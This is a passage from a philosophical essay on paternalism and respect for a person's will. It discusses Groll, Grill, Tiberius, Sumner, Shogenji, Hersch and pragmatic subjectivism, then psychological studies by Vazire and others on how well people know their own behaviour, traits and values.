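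Carl can't give orders of this kind, so his surrogate has to consider only what is good for him. His will still affects what that is. Operating on him while he resists may do him more harm than the tube does him good, and treatments such as dialysis need the patient's cooperation throughout. Groll also suggests that getting his own way may be good for Carl in itself, provided that he has enough of an idea of how his life should go. If considerations like these outweigh the reasons against doing what he wants, Carl's will is substantially decisive.

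At hospital ethics conferences Groll used to hear some clinicians say that an incompetent patient's current wishes count for nothing, while others talked about respecting the patient's autonomy as though he were competent. He thinks both had hold of something true. Carl's wishes have no authority, but they can have a great deal of weight. (Whether a patient is in Bob's position or Carl's is a separate question, which courts answer with a legal test of capacity.)

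Groll then changes Bob's case so that the doctor weighs Bob's wish along with everything else that bears on his good, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. She has done what he wants, because he wants it, but she has still failed to respect his will. Bob could fairly object that the decision wasn't hers to make. The difference would matter in practice if the tube became much safer. A doctor who was weighing Bob's wishes might find that they no longer tipped the balance, and operate, whereas one who treated his will as structurally decisive would tell him the new odds and ask him again.

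Many standard definitions of paternalism don't cover this because they require the paternalist to act against the other person's will. They are also hard to apply to a case in which Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has never considered the idea, so he has no will on the matter for her to oppose, but he would be very upset to find out. Kant's advice to help in secret looks less attractive here, because secrecy removes Ernest's chance to say no as well as sparing him the humiliation of owing Sabina a favor.

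Groll therefore proposes that someone acts paternalistically when she acts for another person's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. This makes Carl's surrogate a paternalist, which Groll accepts because a surrogate's role is to decide purely by someone else's good. But the surrogate does nothing wrong, so Groll needs a further account of when paternalism is wrong.

### Eleanor and Zella

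According to the authority account, paternalism is wrong when the other person's will has authority over the matter and the paternalist doesn't treat it as structurally decisive. This account handles the cases of Bob and Carl well. Groll tests it on Eleanor, who owns a large company and wants to ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' good. She surveys her employees first, and all of them oppose the ban, though without particularly good reasons. She goes ahead with it anyway.

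Groll thinks many people will find this unjustified. But he thinks Eleanor would have done nothing wrong if she had banned trans fats to save money, so her employees can't have a general right to trans fats. A defender of the authority account has to say that people with intact wills have a right against others making such decisions *solely* for their good. Groll applies the same idea to Bob, a patient who wants surgery. Bob has no right to make the doctor operate, but on this account he could demand that she not refuse simply because she thinks surgery would be bad for him. This goes further than Kant, who lets a helper refuse for that reason.

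Zella also owns a large company. Her employees petition her to ban trans fats because it would be good for them. They persuade her, and she introduces the ban. She gives their wishes decisive weight in working out what is good for them, but she doesn't think she needs their permission. By Groll's definition she is a paternalist, and she seems to have done nothing wrong. But her employees' wills are just as intact as those of Eleanor's employees, so the authority account should imply either that both women acted wrongly or that neither did.

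Groll prefers the sound judgment account, which is based on the paternalist's attitude. On this account, paternalism towards someone with an intact will is wrong if the paternalist refuses to treat that will as decisive partly because she believes he is likely to fail to exercise his capacity for sound judgment. Eleanor believes this of her staff, but Zella doesn't. Carl's surrogate doesn't believe it either, because Carl lacks the capacity and so can't fail to exercise it.

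This account is right about the two companies but less convincing about Bob. Suppose a doctor thinks Bob's judgment is excellent and simply likes to make the decisions on her ward. She doesn't distrust him, so the sound judgment account gives no reason to condemn her, but Bob could still object that the decision wasn't hers to make. Groll concedes in a footnote that the account is less intuitive where someone clearly has a right to choose. He also leaves open why it should be wrong to act on a justified belief that someone's judgment is poor, which he calls a hard question. The argument from respect needs an answer to that question if it is to hold when the helper knows better.

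In the 2018 paper, Groll returns to rights and proposes that each competent adult has the right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for that adult's own good. Anyone else needs the adult's authorization, which is often tacit, as it is between partners. This would correctly distinguish the two companies, since Zella's employees asked for the ban and Eleanor's rejected it. Groll's own test case is Fatima, whose doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and she would take it without permission, so Rob hides his keys. Groll holds that Rob wrongs her, even though the keys are his.

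Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, objects that ordinary presents would infringe this proposed right. Amy gives her co-worker Sam a book for his birthday because she is confident he will enjoy it. She acts primarily for his good, he hasn't expressly waived any right, and co-workers aren't close enough for a general waiver to be plausible. Yet she obviously doesn't owe him an apology. If Sam had told her that he dislikes reading and didn't want a book, giving him one would be wrong. Sheintul thinks this is because Amy would be overriding a decision that was his to make. If hard paternalism always infringes a right, she argues, it is the right not to have others take over matters within one's own sphere.

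Sheintul explains the presents better, although her account brings back Feinberg's problem of where to draw the border around a person's own affairs, which Groll had hoped to avoid. She suggests starting with matters such as health, education, close relationships, religion and possessions. Her claim that Rob wrongs Fatima, because choices about Fatima's hearing are her own, is harder to accept. Rob has left Fatima where she would be if he didn't own a car, and she can still take the bus another night and ruin her hearing. Kant's distinction between imposing something on a person and declining to supply it fits the case better. Without that distinction, the daughter would have to buy the ladder unless she had a selfish reason not to.

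### Choices, preferences and values

Groll can speak simply of Bob's will because Bob knows the facts, has a settled view and acts on it. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, points out that much writing about liberty assumes this is true of everyone. But a man may choose one thing, prefer another, and be such that he would prefer a third if he knew the facts. A helper who wants to respect him then has to know which of these to respect.

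Grill thinks that choices deserve some respect even when they are mistakes. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by accident, a colleague has good reason to step in, but it would be a little disrespectful just to swap the wrap on his tray for a hummus one. The reason to respect a choice is easier to see when nothing else is at stake. If the vegetarian doesn't care which of two hummus wraps he gets and takes the one on the left, swapping it for the other is plainly rude.

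Preferences deserve respect too, even when no choice expresses them and satisfying them does the person no good. Grill imagines lending a jacket to a friend who has come on a hike without outdoor clothes. The friend always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones, but she thinks the choice is up to the lender. Grill believes there is still some reason to lend her the trendy one.

When someone's preferences conflict, Grill weighs them by what the person would sacrifice to satisfy them. A man who would pay $5 to eat his cake and $7 to keep it has, on balance, a preference worth $2 for keeping it. Grill gives extra respect to what he calls true preferences, those that could all be satisfied together in the actual world. To find them, he removes the preferences that prevent this, keeping the loss in number and strength as small as possible, and leaves the rest at full strength. For example, a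 man might rush onto an unsafe bridge because he thinks crossing it will save his family. If nothing can save them, his preference for saving them is removed and his preference for staying alive remains, so respect for his true preferences favors stopping him.

The method gives a less comfortable result for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion but carries a card refusing it. The card records a choice, and the patient probably prefers not to have the transfusion. But many Witnesses also hope to live forever in a paradise on earth. Grill doesn't think anyone will, so he excludes that hope from the true preferences, and what remains may favor the transfusion. He concludes that respect itself then provides some reason to give the blood, even against the patient's choice, though he doesn't claim that this reason is always decisive.

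Grill argues persuasively that a helper can fail to respect other things about a person besides his choices. But if respect is the sum of all these things, a doctor could override a patient's religious refusal of a transfusion, count that as a loss of respect, and still claim to have respected him overall. On Groll's account, a competent refusal is not weighed against other considerations. It seems better to use Grill's list to decide what help to offer, and to let a competent person's choice settle what a helper may do to him.

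Grill doesn't list a person's values separately, but he says that preferences reflect people's plans and values, and that a choice deserves more respect the more central it is to someone's life plan. On his account, a helper can't fully respect both a person's choices and their preferences when the two conflict, so she should try to prevent such conflicts. The daughter might ask her father, while he is well and has time to think, what he would want after a bad fall.

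### When a choice goes against someone's values

*Internal and External Paternalism* describes Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old man with a wife and three children. A horse threw him during a competition, and he will be paralyzed and on a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier, when he and his wife discussed this kind of accident, he told her that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern on the ward thinks that he isn't himself and that the doctors should refuse.

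The intern is appealing to Mr. R.'s own values, unlike a doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood because society thinks his religion is mistaken. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, who wrote the paper, calls her approach internal paternalism and the other doctor's external. He thinks the internal kind is easier to justify, especially when the patient could come to recognize the authority of those values by thinking it through. But if Mr. R. has talked the matter over for a long time and still wants to die, he thinks the doctors should concede that this may be what Mr. R. really values.

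Refusing to disconnect Mr. R.'s ventilator imposes something on him in a way that refusing to buy a ladder does not, because the ventilator is attached to his body and will go on working there. So the intern is doing more than declining a request, which Kant allows. Mr. R.'s earlier words are open to doubt too, because he had never been paralyzed when he said them, and Mill distrusted commitments that people make about lives they haven't tried. The same doubt applies to what he says now, since he has lived with paralysis for only a few days.

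His doctors therefore have good reason to ask him to wait, to tell him what life on a ventilator can be like, and to let his wife remind him of what he said. His long-held values should guide all of this, but they don't give the doctors authority to keep refusing, because the man who held them is the competent patient now asking. Similarly, if the father fell ill one winter, lost heart and booked himself into a nursing home, his daughter could tell him that it wasn't like him and offer to run the house until spring, but she would have no right to cancel the room.

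## What theories of well-being imply for a helper

The father's refusal settles what his daughter may do to him, but he wouldn't refuse most of her help. On a free Saturday she could drive him to his bowls club, clear his gutters, or take him to look at ground-floor flats. To choose, she needs some idea of what would make his life go better, and philosophers have disagreed about that since Plato. Nearly every theory gives her some reason to start from what he values, so she doesn't have to resolve the disagreement first. But the reasons differ between theories, and so do the cases in which they no longer apply.

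### Pleasure and desire

Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992) describes hedonism about welfare as the theory that a person's life is going well if he finds it, or its main ingredients, agreeable or satisfying. The classical utilitarians held this theory but explained pleasure in two ways. Jeremy Bentham thought that all pleasures share a quality of pleasantness, which nobody can analyse further. James Mill also described a pleasure as a sensation the person would like to prolong. Either way, people identify their pleasures by introspection, so each person is the best judge of whether he is enjoying himself.

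According to hedonism, the flat is better for him if his days there would be more pleasant, however proud he is of managing alone. A hedonist daughter would treat his values only as evidence of what he will enjoy, and would stop relying on them once she had better evidence.

On a desire theory, getting what he wants is good for him. That calls for a good deal of deference, but to his preferences rather than his values. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, argues that hedonism and desire theories can both miss what a person cares about. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of being offered injections of an addictive drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but you will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which will always be available. If satisfying strong desires makes a life go well, you should accept. Raibley also mentions a diner whose desire for the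 waiter to bring some ketchup is, for the moment, unusually intense. Against hedonism, he describes someone who could get plenty of pleasure from electrodes in her brain, but nothing she cares about, and who finds the thought of such pleasure repugnant and frightening.

A desire theorist can deal with the ketchup example by ranking desires by calm judgment instead of by how strongly people feel them, as the philosopher James Griffin did. But Raibley points out that this brings the theory close to one based on values.

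### Value fulfilment theory

According to Tiberius's value fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil suitable values of their own over time.

A person fully values something when their emotions, motives and judgment all favor it, as the father's do his independence. Fabian (2023), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, quotes Tiberius's requirement that values be "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person". A man who dreads company but thinks he ought to be a great host has a value that suits him badly.

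Fulfilling a value means meeting its standards while still caring about them. Believing that one has met them isn't enough, so a man can fail as a father while feeling sure he is a good one. Reaching a goal after one has stopped caring about it isn't enough either.

Tiberius also requires that a person be able to fulfil her values together. She imagines a man who cares about his work and his family and never has enough time for both. He would probably get more of what matters to him from doing moderately well at both than from giving one up to excel at the other. If he did nothing but work, his health would suffer and eventually so would the work. Anorexia is a much worse conflict, because being thin conflicts with health and even with staying alive, which the person needs for everything else she values.

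On this theory the presumption of deference follows almost directly. If the father's good is to succeed by his own values, a daughter who ignores them has lost sight of what she is trying to promote. Tiberius would have her find out what his core values are, how well he is doing by them, and whether he will go on doing well if nothing changes. She can't work out the single best life for him, because there isn't one. Several lives may be about equally good for a person, and which lives these are changes as he makes choices. Someone who has practised law for twenty years can expect less from medical school than someone choosing a career at eighteen. For the same reason, a move that would have suited the father at sixty may be much worse for him now that all his friends live in his street.

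When a helper knows little about someone, Tiberius suggests starting from values that almost everybody has, such as health, friendship, comfort and security. A charity can do a lot on that basis. These goods count because the people it helps value them, so if it meets someone who doesn't, it has to reconsider what would help that person.

Raibley and Tiberius have since written a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026), they propose that the most essential part of well-being is having values and realising them through one's own agency. Raibley gives the example that a person can spend the same money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday, and these are not equally good for that person.

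The emphasis on agency gives helpers a reason not to do everything for people. If the daughter takes over her father's shopping, he still gets his food but loses something he was proud of doing. Driving him to the shop would let him keep doing it. In his earlier paper, Raibley adds that someone who flourishes has the abilities that make success likely and doesn't succeed by luck. So exercises for the father's bad knee might do more for him than another lucky winter without a fall.

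### Jane's novels

A person's values can be mistaken even if her good depends on them. Tiberius gives the case of Jane, a novelist without talent. Jane values creativity and accomplishment and tries to live by them through writing novels, but the novels will bring her only frustration. Her friend can criticise her novel-writing without appealing to an outside standard, because Jane is failing by standards she already accepts.

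The friend could encourage Jane to take up an art she is better at, or help her see what is creative in something she already does well. Both suggestions leave her deeper values unchanged. They would be harder to make if Jane loved novels for themselves, as the father may love his house. And if she is never going to give up the dream, years of trying to talk her out of it may do her no good.

Tiberius stipulates that Jane will fail, but a real friend who has read two manuscripts might be wrong about the third. Even if he is right, trying to override her values has drawbacks. People stop confiding in a friend who criticises their choices too often, and Jane probably values friendship. So there is usually good reason to help people according to the values they have, even when better ones are available. Tiberius sets conditions that a helper must meet before discounting those values.

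A helper can find it hard to tell even which of a person's values is mistaken. Joe, another of Tiberius's examples, is a gay evangelical Christian who loves a church that condemns his sexuality. Tiberius thinks that, as his friend, she would be inclined to talk him into joining a different church. But he might be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him, or he might not care much about romance. He might also conclude that she had never understood his religion, and lose one of the few people he could talk to about it. From outside, she can tell only that his values conflict. Which of them should give way depends on how much each matters to him.

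*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* raises a general difficulty for theories that base well-being on people's attitudes. Such theories must separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is hard to do while leaving the person with final authority. Tiberius judges an attitude by whether it fits the person's other values and suits her. This works well for Jane and for anorexia, but less well for John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count blades of grass. If counting really suits him and he has no other values it could interfere with, his friends have no reason, on this theory, to think he is wasting his life, and can only doubt that many such people exist.

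### A person's verdict on his own life

In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Sumner gives authority to people's verdicts on their own lives rather than to their values. He holds that someone is doing well if he is happy with his life and his happiness is authentic. The person's verdict is authoritative unless it is uninformed or not autonomous. Petersen (2008) explains and criticises this theory in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*

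The standard example of an uninformed verdict is a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his town respects him. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him to borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling from the firm. For Sumner, a missing fact matters only if it concerns something the person cares about and would change their verdict. If the businessman had found out, he might have called his life a farce, or a great life anyway. Sumner thinks there is no answer he ought to have given.

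Sumner adds an autonomy requirement because people such as the hopeless beggar or the dominated housewife may say they are satisfied because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their expectations. He objects that they never had the chance to form their own values, not that the values they hold are objectively wrong.

A helper who accepted this theory would mostly ask and inform. Suppose the father says he is content, but he doesn't know that the council is about to cancel his bus. His daughter should tell him and ask again. If he still says he is content, then by this theory his life is going well, even if she would hate to live like that. She has more reason to doubt his answer if he has spent years hearing that old men shouldn't be a burden and has learned to ask for very little. She might then offer more than he asks for and see whether he wants it.

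Petersen objects that Sumner's information requirement would discount misery as well as happiness. A man points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. You have never felt worse, but the gun was a toy. Since your terror rested on a false belief, Sumner seems committed to the implausible claim that you weren't badly off while it lasted. A helper should comfort a frightened person even if the gun is a toy, and telling him so would be a very good way to do it. Petersen also thinks it unclear which later verdict has authority. If the businessman, knowing all the facts, called his life a farce at sixty and a success at seventy, Sumner's theory would need a way to choose between them. Raibley adds that some people hardly ever take stock of their lives, and a helper can't defer to a verdict they haven't reached. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme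 form of subjectivism.

### Values that will change

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, also holds that people's own attitudes determine their good, but he assesses it separately at each time in their lives. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions he is aware of match those he values at that time. Shogenji counts anything a person desires, enjoys or believes to be good as something he values. A person can therefore be wrong to pursue something he sincerely wants now if his values will change once he gets it.

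In Shogenji's example, you must choose between becoming a modestly successful musician and living in idle indulgence, and you now value the two equally. Musicians who surround themselves with other musicians tend to value the life more as they go on, whereas idle people run out of new indulgences and get bored. Asking your future self which life was better probably wouldn't settle the choice, because your idle self would hate all that practising and so still prefer idleness.

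To avoid this problem, Shogenji writes W(*x* | *y*) for how well life *x* goes by the values you would have in life *y*. The idle self who shudders at the musician's life is estimating W(musician | idle). Shogenji thinks we should compare W(musician | musician) with W(idle | idle), judging each life by the values that come with it. The result is then the same whichever life you make the comparison from. You regret a choice, in his sense, if some other available life would have gone better by its own values than yours goes by yours. On his account, your values are defective if attaining what you value would lead to such regret, and you should then reshape them by choosing a different course.

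This gives the daughter an argument that Tiberius's case of Jane doesn't. Her father hates the idea of the flat, but he is judging it by the values of a man who lives in a house. She needs to compare how well he would do in the flat, once settled, with how well he will do in the house if he stays. If he would do better in the flat, then on Shogenji's theory his attachment to the house is defective.

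The daughter doesn't know how her father's values will change. Shogenji assumes for simplicity that an adviser does know, and concedes that real uncertainty makes the comparison difficult. A more serious problem is that a life can score well on this test because living it has made the person want less. If a nursing home gradually left the father caring only about lunch, and served him good lunches, it might score higher than a house where he still wanted many things and got only half of them. Sumner's requirement of autonomy would let his daughter object to this, but Shogenji's formula has no such requirement.

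It seems better, then, for a helper to put Shogenji's argument to the person than to treat it as permission to act on a forecast. The daughter could suggest a month's trial in a rented flat, which would give them both some evidence. Shogenji also allows that two lives may be good in such different ways that neither is better, as with a musician who can see that he would have been content as a philosopher. If the house and the flat are like that, neither is better for her father, and she may as well help him get the one he wants.

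### Why an objectivist may defer

According to objective theories, a person's good does not depend on his attitudes. Some of these theories list goods, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure, that improve anybody's life. According to others, people live well by developing their human nature. Sumner argued that no objective standard of well-being is possible, and Badhwar, in *Happiness*, replies that his arguments fail. If she is right, a person can care about all the wrong things, and it may seem that a helper should go by the correct list instead of the person's own values.

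But the daughter can't tell from the list which friends her father should see. Nearly everyone values friendship, health and enjoyment in some form, so what a person cares about is usually a good guide to where he will find the things on the list. Her father also has to take part. She can enrol him in a history class, but she can't make him learn anything, and he is more likely to learn about the railways he has always loved than about the Tudors.

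An objective list of goods may also include running one's own life. Kwarciński (2019), in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being*, describes the ten central capabilities proposed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which include practical reason and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum also warns against what she calls "Platonism", the view that people's desires are so unreliable that they are basically irrelevant to what is good. If self-direction is one of the goods, an objectivist who takes over the father's life to provide him with the others deprives him of self-direction.

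Objectivists also disagree about what belongs on the list. Shogenji suspects that their lists overlap as much as they do because the philosophers who write them have similar backgrounds, and expects a Zen monk's list to be very different, with much more about non-attachment. An objectivist can believe that a correct list exists and still doubt that hers is correct.

Some philosophers combine the two approaches and hold that something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and he also enjoys or values it. On such a hybrid theory, a daughter does her father no good by taking him to concerts he hates, however fine the music, or by helping him with a worthless project he loves, so she should look for something worth doing that he also cares about.

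An objectivist and Tiberius can disagree about someone who is content with very little. If the father's only remaining value were daytime television, and it suited him, a value fulfilment theorist might see nothing to fix. An objectivist would think he was missing a great deal. She would have a reason to keep inviting him out and would regard his lack of interest as an obstacle to his good. She might still defer in the end, out of respect or doubt that she could change him. But her deference would depend on evidence that he values what is really good for him or that interference would backfire, and that evidence might be missing in a particular case.

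### Pragmatic subjectivism

In 2015 Tiberius and the philosopher Daniel Haybron argued for pragmatic subjectivism as a way for governments to avoid choosing between these theories. On this view, a policy meant to improve people's well-being should promote whatever those people think well-being is, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. According to Kwarciński, they point out that a government that officially adopted a subjective theory would be telling its Aristotelian and Catholic citizens that they are wrong about the good life.

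One ground for the view is respect. Haybron and Tiberius hold that autonomous people have sovereign authority over their personal affairs. They infer that a government acting for people's good should be able to justify its policy to them, meaning that they would consent to it if they were moderately well informed and reflective. They add, as Kwarciński also reports, that objectivism about well-being is consistent with any plausible principle of respect. An objectivist official can therefore believe that many citizens are mistaken about their good and still base policy on the citizens' own conceptions of it.

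Their other argument is that we have little reason to trust expert theories. After more than two thousand years, philosophers still disagree about what well-being is, and Haybron and Tiberius think that even people with expert guidance have a substantial chance of being wrong. People's own views, taken together, seem to them the best evidence available. They also think the major theories agree in practice about what matters most for most people, and that most people value those things.

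They want policy to follow people's *personal welfare values*, the values people see as bearing on their own well-being, rather than their preferences. Preferences adapt too easily to bad conditions, so someone who has always been poor may not ask for anything better. Personal welfare values also exclude values that concern only other people or causes. If the father would rather give his money to the lifeboats than heat his bedroom, a policy for his well-being should count the warmth and not the lifeboats.

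The argument from respect applies only to people who can run their own lives, which excludes three-year-olds and people in the last stages of dementia. A surrogate may still have good reason to follow the values that someone with dementia used to hold, but she needs a different argument for doing so.

Haybron and Tiberius argue about governments and leave open what private helpers should do. Some of their reasoning doesn't apply to private helpers. A government acts in the name of all its citizens, including those who reject its idea of a good life, and it usually pays for its policies with their taxes. A daughter who helps her father acts in her own name and uses her own time. If she gives him a book because she thinks reading would be good for him, she isn't using his authority against him, and, as Kant held, she may decline to buy what she thinks will harm him. She also knows him, so she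 has less need than a government to rely on what people in general say they care about.

But she has no better theory of well-being than the ministry does. She knows a lot about what her father enjoys and fears, but she can't conclude from this whether an independent life is better than a safe one. She can also use the test of justifiability more easily than a government can. A government has to imagine what millions of citizens would accept if they were better informed, while she can tell her father the facts and ask him.

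The argument therefore applies almost fully to doctors, charities and officials, who help strangers and often control something those people need. It applies less strictly to friends and relatives, who can offer each other help based on their own ideas of a good life, as long as the other person is free to refuse. But a friend or relative who does more than offer is in much the same position as a government. An example is a son who holds power of attorney over his mother's savings while she can still decide for herself.

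### Hersch's objection

In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch thinks pragmatic subjectivism is the most promising attempt to make well-being policy without a theory of well-being, but that it still fails. If a policy promotes only things on which all the major theories agree, such as health and freedom from suffering, then any of the theories would support it and pragmatic subjectivism adds nothing. It would be useful only where the theories disagree, and Hersch finds two problems with it in those cases.

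One difficulty is how to tell someone's personal welfare values from their other values. This is easy in the lifeboat example, but harder when people care about their children's success, their country or their faith. To sort these, an official seems to need a view about what counts as part of a person's well-being. Haybron and Tiberius set the question aside as a practical one.

The other problem is the claim that people's welfare values tend not to be radically mistaken. Hersch asks how anyone could know that without a standard to check them against. If the standard is a theory of well-being, pragmatic subjectivism is no longer neutral. If officials trust people's values without exception, they have in effect adopted subjectivism, because they have ruled out that someone could be mistaken in, for example, valuing avoiding medical treatment. Hersch concludes that the epistemology of well-being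 "has no favorites". Kwarciński similarly argues that pragmatic subjectivism is itself a substantive theory based on values, and he doubts that officials can find out people's personal standards.

The best reply relies mainly on the argument from respect. A government that goes by citizens' values because they have authority over their own lives doesn't need to believe that they are mostly right, just as an executor can carry out a will without thinking that the dead woman chose her heirs wisely. The executor does take a position, which is that people are entitled to leave their property as they please. Pragmatic subjectivists likewise take a position on who has authority over a person's life. Kwarciński is right that this is a substantive commitment, but it is not a theory of what makes a life go well.

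This reply also answers the charge of redundancy. The theories may all imply that safety and independence are both good for the father without settling how much of one is worth giving up for the other. His values rank the two. A helper who follows that ranking out of respect doesn't have to show that it is correct or, on Whately's account of presumption, even think that it probably is.

The argument for deference based on flaws in expert theories is weaker. We don't need a standard of well-being to see that theories that contradict one another can't all be true. But Hersch is right that this shows only that experts are often wrong, not that ordinary people are right. To show that they are, a helper would need a theory of well-being, or at least evidence that people who follow their own values do better on measures that different theories accept.

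Sorting a person's values is also less of a problem for private helpers than for officials. The daughter can ask her father whether he thinks of the lifeboats as part of his own good or as something he would give up comfort for. If he isn't sure, she can still help with the lifeboats, because she doesn't have to limit her help to his well-being.

Hersch proposes a compromise between theories. He compares it to three friends watching volleyball on television because one likes ball games, one likes sports without physical contact and one likes team sports. He takes one core requirement from each family of theories and concludes that, for policy purposes, well-being consists of experiences that are real and that the person endorses. Suppose the daughter secretly paid the neighbours to do her father's chores before he got to them, and he still believed that he managed alone. He would endorse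 what he thought was happening, but it wouldn't count towards his well-being because it wasn't real.

This compromise still gives deference a large role, because nothing counts towards a person's well-being unless he endorses it. Hersch notes that if nothing could be good for us without our endorsement, forcing people to do what is good for them would be a contradiction in terms. He doesn't claim that the compromise is the truth about well-being, and an objectivist could reject the endorsement requirement. But an official who replaced pragmatic subjectivism with Hersch's account would still have to find out what people endorse before he could benefit them.

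Hersch's objection matters most for people whom the argument from respect doesn't cover, such as Groll's Carl, who has never been competent. A surrogate deciding for Carl has to weigh his opposition to surgery against the extra years surgery would give him, and how much his opposition should count depends on which theory of well-being she accepts.

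## Experiments on how well people know themselves

Hersch asked how anyone could know that people's values are mostly sound without a standard to check them against. Psychologists have asked an easier question, whether people know what they value, but they face a similar difficulty. To test the father's claim that he cares about independence, they would need a measure of what he cares about that doesn't depend on his word, and nobody has a very good one. They have mostly tested how well people report or predict things a researcher can check, such as what they do all day, how they perform under pressure, which of two houses they pick, and how they feel after an event. Some of these are much closer to values than others.

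### Everyday behaviour

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), the psychologists Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl first asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, how accurately they thought people judge 25 of their own everyday behaviours, and the same behaviours in others they know well. The participants expected people to judge themselves more accurately on every behaviour except laughing, where they expected no difference. The average gap between the two ratings was about one standard deviation, which is very large.

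Eighty students rated how often they did things such as arguing, watching television and talking on the phone, compared with the average person. Their friends, parents and partners rated them too. The students then wore a small recorder for four days. It switched on for thirty seconds every twelve and a half minutes, and they couldn't tell when. Research assistants listened to about 300 clips per student and noted what the student was doing in each.

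Vazire and Mehl measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the recorded behaviour and 0 when the two are unrelated. Across 20 behaviours, the students' ratings of themselves had an average correlation of 0.26 with what they did, the same as the combined ratings of people close to them. A single friend's ratings averaged 0.23. Students were more accurate than the others about how much they themselves argued (0.28 against −0.05), while the others were more accurate about how much time the students spent in class (0.33 against 0.07). For several behaviours, the two sets of ratings together predicted what students did better than either set alone.

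Four days is a short sample of anyone's life, so even a perfect judge would not have scored 1. But the students had two advantages over the people who rated them, since they could act to match their own ratings and many of the raters didn't live in the same town.

Vazire and Mehl tested knowledge of people's behaviour, not of their values, and they acknowledge that counting what people do leaves out what it is like to be them. A student may value her friends more than anything and hardly see them in the month before her exams. Still, behaviour is part of the evidence about values. Before the daughter could ask her father why he claimed to value independence while a neighbour ran the house, she had to know how much the neighbour was doing. Her father's account of that may be no more reliable than the neighbour's.

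### Inner states and flattering traits

Vazire later proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model. It predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, but that others judge them more accurately on highly evaluative traits, which people strongly want to have or to avoid, such as intelligence. Vazire (2010) tested the model in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, in which 165 people rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them.

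She describes the tasks in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*. To measure anxiety, she had people give a speech on what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern experimenter, who told them that experts would evaluate it. Coders watched the videos and counted signs of nerves, such as fidgeting hands. People's own ratings predicted anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends' ratings did. The two sets of ratings did equally well on talkativeness and assertiveness, and the friends' ratings did better on intelligence and creativity.

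The friends were better judges of people's intelligence than the people themselves, even though the friends' ratings were higher. The friends gave their highest ratings to those who scored highest on the tests, while people's ratings of themselves were less closely related to their scores.

A later study of schoolchildren only partly matched Vazire's model. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave ability tests to 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18, and asked each pupil and two randomly chosen classmates to estimate the pupil's abilities. Among the 14-year-olds, classmates could judge a pupil's verbal intelligence but the pupil could not, as the model would suggest. The 18-year-olds had some insight into their own verbal intelligence. Only the pupils themselves could judge how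 well they managed their emotions. Both pupils and classmates could judge the pupil's creativity, whereas in Vazire's study friends had the advantage. *Believing in one's abilities*, which summarises a series of such studies, reports much the same pattern, with verbal intelligence often more visible to others than to the person.

Neither experiment tested knowledge of values. The results for anxiety and self-esteem are the most relevant, because valuing something partly consists of having emotions about it. If people know better than their friends how nervous they are, even when nervousness is measured by visible fidgeting, they probably also know better how much a loss would upset them once it happened. Vazire thinks people typically know their own fears, hopes and preferences better than anyone else does, and in an article for the Association for Psychological Science she advises trusting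 them about their mental and emotional lives. That is a reasonable extension of her results, but she didn't test hopes or preferences, and she adds that people sometimes get their preferences wrong.

The results for intelligence and creativity give Jane's friend some reason to trust his own opinion of her talent as a novelist over hers, though not much, because Neubauer and colleagues measured creativity by asking for unusual uses of an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe. The results give him no reason to think he knows better than Jane how much she cares about writing. If he tells her what he thinks of her manuscripts, he will probably have to do it more than once, since Vazire found that small amounts of feedback have little effect on how people see themselves.

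### What people weigh when they choose

In 1977 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett argued that people have little access to the causes of their choices and mostly construct explanations afterwards. If that were true of choices generally, the father's account of why he wants to stay in the house would be little more reliable than a stranger's guess.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how accurately people can report the weight they give to different factors in a choice. In two of their studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes that differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers inferred each person's actual weights from the choices and correlated them with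 that person's reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, and the average correlation was 0.57. Each study had about 240 American participants after exclusions.

These people might have inferred their weights from their choices, as anyone else could. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who made the choices still did better, even without such payment. For homes, their reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44. Senior professors were the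 least accurate, predicting 0.32.

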